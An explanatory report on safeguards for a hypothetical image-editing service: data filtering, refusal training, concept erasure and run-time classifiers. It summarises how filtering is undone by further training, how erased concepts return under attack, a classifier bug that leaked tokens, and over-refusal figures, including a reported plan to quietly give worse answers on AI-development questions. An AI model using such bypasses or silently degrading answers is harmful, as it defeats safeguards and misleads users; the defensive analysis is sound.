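Because a model may be able to combine depictions of children with sexual content, a developer can try to remove one of the two from its training data. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping depictions of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing children works. They could not lawfully test with CSAM, so as a stand-in they tested whether a model could still produce a child wearing glasses after a filter had removed the children from its training data.

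The first problem was the filter's accuracy. The team compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from the picture, the caption or both. The best method found 94 per cent of the pictures of children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. Filtering that dataset of 2.3 million pictures removed over a quarter of it and still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children.

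Filtering made the stand-in for abuse material harder to generate, but someone who could only enter prompts still needed at most 12 attempts to have a high probability of success. The people in the images looked at least six years older on average, which is a real effect if it carries over to abuse material. Someone with the model's weights could remove most of the protection with a short period of further training. The researchers conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

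Filtering also had side effects. Depending on the dataset, models had more trouble drawing a playground, and the mothers they drew looked older or more like paintings.

The experiment used glasses as a crude substitute for sexual content, and its models were small, so the exact numbers may not transfer to a commercial system. A commercial developer would still have difficulty finding every child in a billion pictures. The experiment also didn't address editors like Pellworth's, where users upload the photograph and a child in it reaches the model even if the training data contained no children. Removing sexual content looks like the better choice for Pellworth, although it is harder to define.

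### Facts and proteins

Filtering has had more success with language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, using harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Their filter had two stages. The first let through documents with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, more than 90 per cent of the collection. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, 8 or 9 per cent of the total.

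The filtered models scored close to chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge and well below the unfiltered model on another. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The safeguards developers usually add after pre-training have tended to fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas training the image generator on unrelated safe pictures had undone most of the benefit.

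A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the researchers put a relevant passage into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what its developers had removed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in October, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and biologists use it to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed different sets of viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the data.

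Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. The loss grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much on the rest. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so the average makes the effect look broader than it was.

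Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost increased with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100, which suggests that ten thousand training steps is a weaker barrier than it sounds. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and getting that text may be harder than the training. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases.

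### Why the results differ

A plausible explanation is that a missing fact is harder to replace than a missing picture. A language model trained without descriptions of a particular laboratory technique can't deduce it from unrelated text. An image model trained without nudes has still been trained on pictures that show most parts of the body. O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction for language models. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but works poorly against general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Extending their hypothesis to explain the difference between text and pictures is an interpretation that none of the four filtering studies tests.

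Creţu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They asked an image model for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, and no prompt they tried produced it. Leaving material out of training can evidently keep a model from producing pictures, as it can with facts, when the remaining data contains nothing to build them from. Further training on pictures of the character taught the model to draw it, so even perfect filtering would not stop someone who has the weights from training the model on the removed material.

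The protein results fit the explanation less well. Knowledge of viral sequences is very specific, yet the models relearned it with little additional training. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone also closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral mutations, a result closer to the image generator's than to those in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to recombination. The strict text filter removed about seven times as large a share of the data as the image filter did, and a multiple-choice biology test measures something different from a count of unsafe pictures. An experiment that varied only whether the remaining data contained the parts needed for recombination would test the explanation better than any comparison between these papers.

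### What it costs Pellworth

Comparing hashes is cheap. Most of the cost comes from classifying pictures, and it depends mainly on how many there are. Friedrich and colleagues needed about 370 hours of processor time to label their 7.94 million pictures with one classifier, roughly three times as long as an average training run in the same study. At $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume, labelling 10 million pictures would cost Pellworth a little under $2,000. Labelling all of LAION-5B at the same speed would cost about $1 million.

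Labels can be reused, so filtering the data for a second model takes less work than for the first. Pellworth could also copy the two-stage design from *Deep Ignorance* and send only doubtful pictures to the classifier that needs more compute. But captions are a weaker guide than full documents. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, the best caption-only method missed about a third or more of the children. A fast image classifier would be a safer first stage.

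If Pellworth removes all nudity, the larger drawback may be that its customers lose the anatomical drawings and statues that the written requirement protects. Pellworth decides to remove pornography and keep medical and artistic nudes, and it records that the model will still be able to compose a realistic naked body. Its limit is 1 violating picture per 1,000 prompts that seek one. The filtered model in *No Safe Dose* produced 183 unsafe pictures per 1,000 adversarial prompts. Those prompts covered other subjects too, but the gap is so wide that most of the reduction has to come from refusal training and run-time filters.

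## Training the model to decline

Pellworth can next try to stop prohibited pictures in post-training, by teaching the model not to draw them even though it still can. The methods are easiest to understand in language models, which can decline a request in words. An image model can't, so its developer has to make it draw something else.

### Learning from examples

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs prompts with ideal responses and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to respond similarly. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, the ideal response is a refusal. The examples should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a medical student's question about treating nerve agent poisoning, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse whenever the words "nerve agent" appear. *Every Sample Counts*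 (2026) turns both aims into explicit limits, requiring a high probability of refusal for unsafe prompts and a low one for every safe prompt.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to create examples for safety training. Reflection, an AI company, trained one copy of its open-weight language model Beam for safety and later merged it with a copy trained for coding and other skills. To make the safety examples, the company gave a model its written policy and a request, then collected several responses along with the reasoning behind them. An AI judge discarded responses that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer read like a recitation of the policy.

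Reflection then trained the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that the model would have to apply the principles without seeing them. After each round, Reflection searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6 per cent of the final set.

### Helpfulness subject to a safety limit

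Examples can't cover every request, so developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer.

When people choose the better of two responses, they can have to guess how to weigh helpfulness against safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer, where a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

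Training then pursues both aims in one objective, given here in a slightly simplified form of the version in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026):

maximise over θ: E[R(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

- x is a prompt, and y is the model's response to it.
- θ stands for the parameters that training can change, π for the model with those parameters, and π₀ for a frozen copy from before this training.
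- R(x, y) is the reward model's score for helpfulness.
- C(x, y) is the cost model's score for harm, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.
- E means the average over prompts and responses.
- τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept.
- D(π, π₀) measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of the frozen copy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the penalty for drifting.

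To enforce the limit, the training software maximises R − λ(C − τ), minus the drift penalty. It raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is above the limit τ and lowers it when the average is below. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 5 for helpfulness (R) and 3 for cost (C), while a refusal scores 1 and −1. If τ is zero and λ is 0.5, the full answer gets 3.5 and the refusal 1.5, so training favours the dangerous answer. Once λ rises above 1, the refusal scores higher.

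The limit applies only to the average across responses. Dai and colleagues first applied it to every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each one complies. A model can therefore stay within the limit and occasionally produce a severely harmful response, if its other responses are harmless enough. An average limit is poorly suited to CSAM and to an EU rule that requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" prohibited output. A later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

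Reflection's results show how hard it is to improve a model's handling of harmful and harmless requests at the same time. Its reward was pass or fail, and the model passed by answering a harmless request or by refusing or redirecting a harmful one. The training tasks included five harmful requests for each harmless one. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success on harmful requests by 8.3 per cent, in relative terms, and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 per cent. Later merging the model with the other copy reversed part of the gain and most of the loss. On Reflection's own test, the released model refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

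Using a larger model helped more than any change to the training recipe that Reflection describes. In early versions, going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same safety data nearly halved needless refusals, but success on harmful requests dropped by 3.1 per cent. Pellworth can't afford such an increase in model size.

### Rewarding the most useful safe answer

Whether a model with plain refusal training declines a request depends heavily on how the user words it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information.

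The researchers, who work at OpenAI, proposed judging the response instead of the request. They call this safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response then earns the reward

r = h × s

where s measures safety, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. With invented scores, four responses to a risky question might compare like this:

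| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A fuller explanation that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The bare refusal gets almost no reward, so training moves the model towards the general explanation. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. In Safe RLHF, helpfulness can still outweigh poor safety while λ is low. The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which is that a mild violation can score higher than a fully compliant answer if it is helpful enough.

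Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect by training two models that differed only in their safety training, then testing them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader found the safe-completion model safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious requests also scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety advice a 2.

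The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from the last row of the table, but they did not test that explanation.

Human reviewers provide better evidence, because they judged responses to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent; the rest were ties.

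Failures also became less severe in OpenAI's released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of those from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training alone.

OpenAI has kept the approach. The main safety metric in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the rate of safe completions, measured with external safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. It also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

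Other researchers have kept more of the existing boundary between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves it unchanged and tries to make the refusals more constructive. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains the reasoning that comes before the answer. It rewards a model for exploring the dangerous readings of a request and then returning to a safe response, so that the model doesn't refuse as soon as it finds a dangerous reading.

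### Removing a concept from an image model

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. The network predicts the noise at each step, based partly on the prompt. An engineer can run the network once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the word shifts the picture.

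A method called ESD uses this difference to change the parameters. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, it trains a copy of the model so that the copy's prediction for "nudity" matches

N(empty) − η × [N(nudity) − N(empty)]

where N is the original model's noise prediction for a prompt and η sets the strength of the removal. After training, the word "nudity" pushes a picture away from nudity. Researchers call this unlearning or concept erasure, but the formula changes how the network responds to a word and doesn't directly delete what it has learned about bodies.

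Kim and colleagues tested ten removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the model. These are the results for five of them:

| Method | Nudity, no attack | Nudity, under a severe attack | "Person" score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2% | 56.8% | 0.97 | 14.12 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 53.4% | 0.89 | 13.75 |
| MACE | 0.0% | 61.8% | 0.95 | 12.70 |
| AGE | 0.2% | 27.3% | 0.79 | 11.25 |
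| STEREO | 0.0% | 19.6% | 0.11 | 17.83 |
| ReCARE | 0.0% | 11.1% | 0.94 | 13.85 |

The nudity columns give the share of pictures that still contained nudity. For the "person" score, the researchers asked for lawful pictures of people and counted how often image-matching software chose "person" over 80 unrelated words. STEREO removed nudity thoroughly, but its "person" score fell to 0.11 because the people in its pictures were barely recognisable.

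ReCARE, the team's own method, avoids most of this damage. It collects harmless words that go with pictures of nudity, such as "person", and trains the model to keep drawing what they describe as before. The team also designed the score, so independent tests would be welcome. The score agreed well with human counts, but it depends on the matching model used to calculate it. With a different one, the original model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.47, AGE's from 0.79 to 0.12, and ReCARE's to 0.40.

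Overall image quality doesn't reveal this kind of damage. AGE had the best FID in the table and still lost about a fifth of its "person" score. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains that this happens because most subjects in standard quality tests have little to do with the removed concept. A test for Pellworth would have to use rashes, statues and swimmers. Pellworth also can't assume that a method that preserves one related concept will preserve another. MACE kept people when it removed nudity, but when it removed Van Gogh's style, its score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.05.

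### Steering a picture while the model makes it

Guided generation does not change the model's parameters. Instead, it corrects the noise prediction at each step. Simple versions subtract the direction associated with unsafe content across the whole image, which can spoil harmless parts of it. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) correct only the unsafe parts.

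The software first checks whether the picture is heading towards a prohibited concept. If so, it finds the region that resembles a stored example, such as a naked body, and pushes it towards a paired alternative, such as a clothed person. The developer can edit the examples without training, but the extra predictions add computing time to each picture.

Kil and colleagues also found that common detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe. A method that ruins every picture could therefore get an excellent safety score. Their own evaluation uses four labels, including one for images that are no longer relevant to the prompt.

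### Suppressed behaviour and absent capability

Refusal training and concept removal change the model's weights, so they are built in even in the strictest sense, and anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Guided generation is code that runs alongside the model, so someone who has the weights can leave it out.

Changing the parameters doesn't necessarily remove the capability, however. A model with suppressed behaviour can still produce prohibited material but normally doesn't, whereas a model without the capability would have to learn something new to produce it. Testing with ordinary prompts often doesn't reveal the difference. MACE produced no nudity without an attack, but under attack it produced slightly more than the original model. Kim and colleagues note that an erased concept can often return without any change to the parameters, so much of the ability must remain. Likewise,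 o3 refused to give information that it had supplied when the question was worded differently.

Further training can unintentionally weaken the suppression. Merging the two copies of Beam cut its success on harmful requests by 4.4 per cent, and in *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output. A business customer that fine-tuned Pellworth's model on its own product photographs could also raise that rate without noticing. Deliberate retraining is a greater threat because, as O'Brien and colleagues noted, safeguards of this kind tend to fail quickly under it.

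Suppression is still useful because people who use a hosted service can't retrain the model, and most never attempt an attack. Developers are also getting better at it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its cybersecurity rules, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI builds some of its attack tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models. The company still uses separate classifiers and monitoring as well as training.

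There is no sharp line between a suppressed capability and an absent one, because a model trained on filtered data can also acquire what it lacks. The effort required can range from rewording a prompt, to an hour of training, to obtaining a dataset that is hard to get. Pellworth should record which of these would defeat each of its controls instead of writing that the model "cannot" produce something.

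### When training is the right step

| | Filter the training data | Train the finished model | Add a run-time filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Classifying every item, then a full training run | Examples, scoring and a shorter training run | A check on every request for as long as the service runs |
| Time to change a rule | Until the next full training run | Hours or days, plus a full retest | Often the same day |
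| Precision | Removes whole kinds of material | Can follow the meaning of a conversation; blunter for pictures | Can use the upload, the account and a threshold for each case |

Training a chatbot to decline is the best choice when the rule depends on how much detail an answer gives. Removing chemistry from the training data would also remove harmless chemistry, and a separate filter may be able to stop a bad answer but not write a better one.

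Removing concepts from image models is attractive because it is cheap. Kim and colleagues used ReCARE to remove nudity in 28 minutes on one chip, which costs about $2 at $4 an hour, though a larger modern model would cost more. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. This would help Pellworth block fake pictures of film stars, but it would not protect a classmate, because the user uploads her photograph to the editor instead of typing her name.

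Even when a removal takes only seconds, the model needs a long retest because changing its parameters can affect any picture it generates. If users discover a new form of abuse on a Friday, Pellworth should block it with a run-time rule that evening and consider retraining later. Training is also unsuitable for enforcing rules about consent, which can't be determined from a picture, and rules that differ between countries or customers.

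Pellworth decides to remove photorealistic sexual acts from the model's parameters but to keep medical and artistic nudity, as it did with its training data. In the editor, it turns on guidance towards clothed bodies only when the upload shows a recognisable person, the same condition that triggers its strict filter setting. It will have to test this combination itself, because the published results are for pictures generated from text. Those results also suggest that Pellworth will need further safeguards, since even ReCARE produced nudity in 111 of every 1,000 pictures under attack, well above Pellworth's limit of 1 in 1,000.

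## Filtering prompts and outputs at run time

Pellworth's trained model will still generate some images it shouldn't, so the service also needs run-time filters. The main difficulty is that prohibited requests are so rare that a filter that correctly passes 99.5 per cent of lawful requests can still be wrong almost every time it blocks a request.

### One request from prompt to reply

A customer uploads a photograph of a colleague at an office party and asks Pellworth's image editor to put her in lingerie. Pellworth's written rule forbids this.

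Pellworth checks the prompt first. One classifier checks the customer's text and another checks the photograph, and if either flags the request, the job ends. Stopping a job here costs the least because Pellworth hasn't yet paid to generate a picture. The service described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* also screens requests before they reach the generator.

Suppose the customer words the request vaguely enough to pass. The model then generates a picture, and its training may lead it to draw the woman fully dressed. If it doesn't, the output check examines the finished picture. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to monitor both the images that users supply and the ones the generator returns. An output check doesn't depend on predicting what the model will draw, but it runs after Pellworth has already paid for the generation.

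Finally, the service either delivers the picture or explains why it won't. A developer's forum post, *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, reproduces the error message from OpenAI's image API after a block, which includes the stage ("output") and the category ("sexual"). These details help an honest developer find the problem, but they also help an attacker learn which check to work around.

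A chatbot company can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5.2 model, sends most of the flagged ones to a less capable model, and tells the user. It blocks some others outright. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling anyone, but it dropped the secrecy within days of the launch after an outcry.

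Sound and video need more checks. OpenAI says its *Sora 2* classifiers examine material including prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. *AudioGuard* (2026) combines a sound classifier with speech recognition and a text filter, because transcripts don't capture sounds such as screams.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier turns content into a score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means the content resembles the prohibited examples in the classifier's training data. Someone chooses the threshold for blocking. A picture that scores 0.6 gets through if Pellworth blocks at 0.7, but not if it blocks at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited content but also blocks more permitted content.

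One good way to choose a threshold is to decide first how many lawful requests the service can acceptably refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifiers resisted attacks. Without a common refusal rate, a classifier could look better merely because it refused more requests.

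Text needs a more elaborate rule, because users see a chatbot's answer while the model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that scores the answer after every token. It stops the answer if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The high threshold catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful.

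The software that acts on a classifier's decision can also fail. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early filter, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a paragraph of instructions, after the classifier had flagged an answer (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

Companies sometimes block requests that they know are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Just after the launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got an answer from a weaker model.

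Two months later, Anthropic cut these biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the reduction to more detailed rules about harmless uses, new training data and a retrained classifier. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have reduced the fallbacks, but it would then have missed more of the dangerous requests.

### Rules, trained classifiers and models that read a policy

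The simplest filters are rules, such as a list of forbidden words or a comparison with hashes of known images. They need almost no computing power, and an engineer can add one in minutes. But a word list doesn't account for context, so a ban on "shoot" will also block photographers' prompts. Pellworth can check uploads against hash lists, but the lists are nearly useless for its model's output because each picture is new.

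Small classifiers trained on labelled examples run quickly and need little compute. However, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they have to infer the policy from those examples, so changing the policy means retraining them. The training set can be small; in a Google tutorial for developers, 200 labelled texts were enough to train a usable hate-speech classifier.

The third option is a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether the content breaks it. Pellworth could then change its bikini rule by editing a sentence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way. OpenAI warns that it is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025),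 the larger version judged content against several policies at once and got every label right for only 46.3 per cent of items. The test is harsh because one wrong label fails the item, but the result suggests giving such a model one policy at a time.

Some newer models combine the last two approaches. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small NVIDIA model that has learned a standard list of harms and can also apply a customer's own policy. The model reads both text and images.

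The next table compares how well guard models, as these filters are usually called, judge chatbot answers. F1 combines recall and precision into one score, 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), given here out of 100. Most of the accuracy figures come from Lenin and colleagues, who took many of the competing models' scores from other reports.

| Guard model (parameters) | How it judges | F1, English | F1, 17 languages | Delay |
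|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8 billion) | Trained classifier, every token | 83.6 | 83.1, by a separate version | 22–24 ms per token |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4 billion) | Trained classifier, whole answer | 83.6 | 78.1 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4 billion) | Trained classifier, every token | 81.0 | 75.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | Reads a policy | 80.9 | 80.0, on a slightly different set | – |
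| Nemotron 3.5 (4 billion) | Trained classifier, can read a policy | 80.2 | – | 76 ms for a picture with text |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | Trained classifier, whole answer | 68.9 | 53.4 | 118 ms for a picture with text |

HaloGuard's lead is less certain than it looks. Its developers chose the thresholds on the same English benchmarks they report, although the score fell only to 83.3 in a check on held-out halves. They also built part of the training data around mistakes an earlier version made on those benchmarks. They removed copies of the test items, but a new test would still be fairer. The benchmarks also contain errors. The team reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4 per cent to wrong benchmark labels. A difference of a point or two in the table therefore means little.

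Language coverage has grown quickly. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, found that existing filters dealt mainly with text, chatbots and English. Qwen3Guard now covers 119 languages, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron on 12. But a filter may not be equally accurate in every language it covers, so Pellworth still has to test French and German separately.

The delay depends on the equipment and on what the filter has to output. *BabelSafe* (2026) measured an average of 0.05 seconds per check for a Llama Guard model with 1 billion parameters and 0.28 seconds for Llama Guard 4, more than twice the time in NVIDIA's test. Customers who already wait several seconds for a picture would hardly notice either delay. A filter that scores tokens can run while the chatbot generates the next one, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the chatbot.

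For Pellworth, the ability to read images matters more than a few points of F1, which rules out most of the models in the table. Nemotron averaged 81 on two tests of unsafe requests that combine text and images, and the best competing model averaged 68. But 99 per cent of Nemotron's human-labelled training images were real photographs or text on a plain background, so Pellworth can't assume that it will perform equally well on generated images.

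### Ten million requests a day

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a filter will perform in a real service, because prohibited material makes up about half of many benchmarks and very little of most services' traffic. Pellworth's original filters, an invented example, stopped 90 per cent of prohibited requests and 2 per cent of lawful ones. They would have an F1 of 94 on a test set that is half prohibited, but only 46 on Pellworth's traffic, where 1 request in 100 is prohibited.

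The effect is stronger in a large service. Take one with 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek prohibited material. Its filter detects 95 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the rest. It catches 950 and misses 50, but it also blocks about 50,000 lawful requests. The share of blocks that are correct is

p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of requests that are prohibited, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here p is 0.0001, and the answer is 1.9 per cent. More than 98 of every 100 people blocked have done nothing wrong.

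A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more prohibited requests. The service can do better by sending only the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check and blocking those that the second check also flags. Suppose the second check flags 98 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| Per day | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests caught | 950 | 931 |
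| Prohibited requests missed | 50 | 69 |
| Lawful requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 48% |

The second check handles only about 51,000 requests, or half of 1 per cent of the traffic, so it can be slow. It prevents 49,000 people from being wrongly blocked but adds 19 misses. That is a very good trade-off for most kinds of material, but it may not be for CSAM. In those cases, Pellworth could keep the first block in place and use the second check only to decide which cases to escalate.

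The second check can't catch the 50 requests that the first one missed, because it never receives them. The first threshold should therefore be low, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing time.

### What filtering costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the overhead of run-time filters. The figures are for classifiers that protect its chatbot against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

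Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of both kinds of content, and the team varied them by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known attack techniques. The team then trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

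The system refused more than 95 per cent of attempted attacks in a test set with the classifiers, and 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised its refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a service with 10 million requests a day, the higher refusal rate would mean 38,000 more refusals daily.

The successor is far cheaper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its computing cost at about 1 per cent and its refusal rate at 0.05 per cent, or 5,000 requests in every 10 million. Cunningham and colleagues reached this in stages, and simple arithmetic shows where most of the later savings came from. If an accurate classifier costs 1 unit to run on all traffic, a cascade of two checks costs

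cost of the first check + share of traffic sent on × 1

Their first cascade screened everything with a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second one, and sent on roughly 10 per cent. Its total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final version replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and sends on about 5.5 per cent, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's total, which matches the team's own finding.

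It is less clear how much the new design reduced refusals. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent fall from the original 0.38 per cent, but when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design with comparable settings, it refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic. Compared with that figure, the new design cut refusals by about a third. The intermediate cascade refused fewer requests than the new design, 0.036 per cent, but was less resistant to attack.

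Filters that reason about a policy need more computing power. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that such reasoning had used up to 16 per cent of all computing in some recent launches. It limits this computing by using small classifiers to select what the reasoning model reviews, and sometimes by running the review after the user has received the content. A review at that stage can still help in closing an account, but it can't prevent the user from receiving a fake nude.

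Pellworth's costs differ because it is small. Checking the upload and the result for 10,000 requests a day takes about 25 minutes of computing at Nemotron's speed, but customers arrive at all hours, so a chip has to be available all day. At $4 an hour, that comes to about $35,000 a year, nearly all of it for idle time. Pellworth can reduce the bill by running the filter on the same chip as the generator. It could also try a probe, since it has access to its own model's internal numbers, but Anthropic's results are for a chatbot and may not carry over to pictures. The greeting-card shop can't use a probe if it reaches the model only through Pellworth's API.

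### When the model and the filter fail together

In the cascade, the service blocked a request only if both checks flagged it. With layered safeguards, any one layer can usually block a request. Failures that both layers share matter here too, when one layer is the model's own training and the other is a filter.

If a service receives 1,000 prohibited requests and the model complies with 10 per cent of them, it produces 100 prohibited pictures. An output filter that misses 5 per cent of these lets 5 through, or 0.5 per cent of the requests. But the requests that get past the model's training are often disguised, and the resulting pictures may be unusual too. If the filter misses 40 per cent of those pictures, 40 get through, or 4 per cent of the requests.

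The same filter can have two accurate miss rates. A supplier might measure 5 per cent on a standard collection of prohibited pictures, while Pellworth measures 40 per cent on the prohibited pictures its own model produced despite its training. Only Pellworth's figure shows how well the training and the filter work together.

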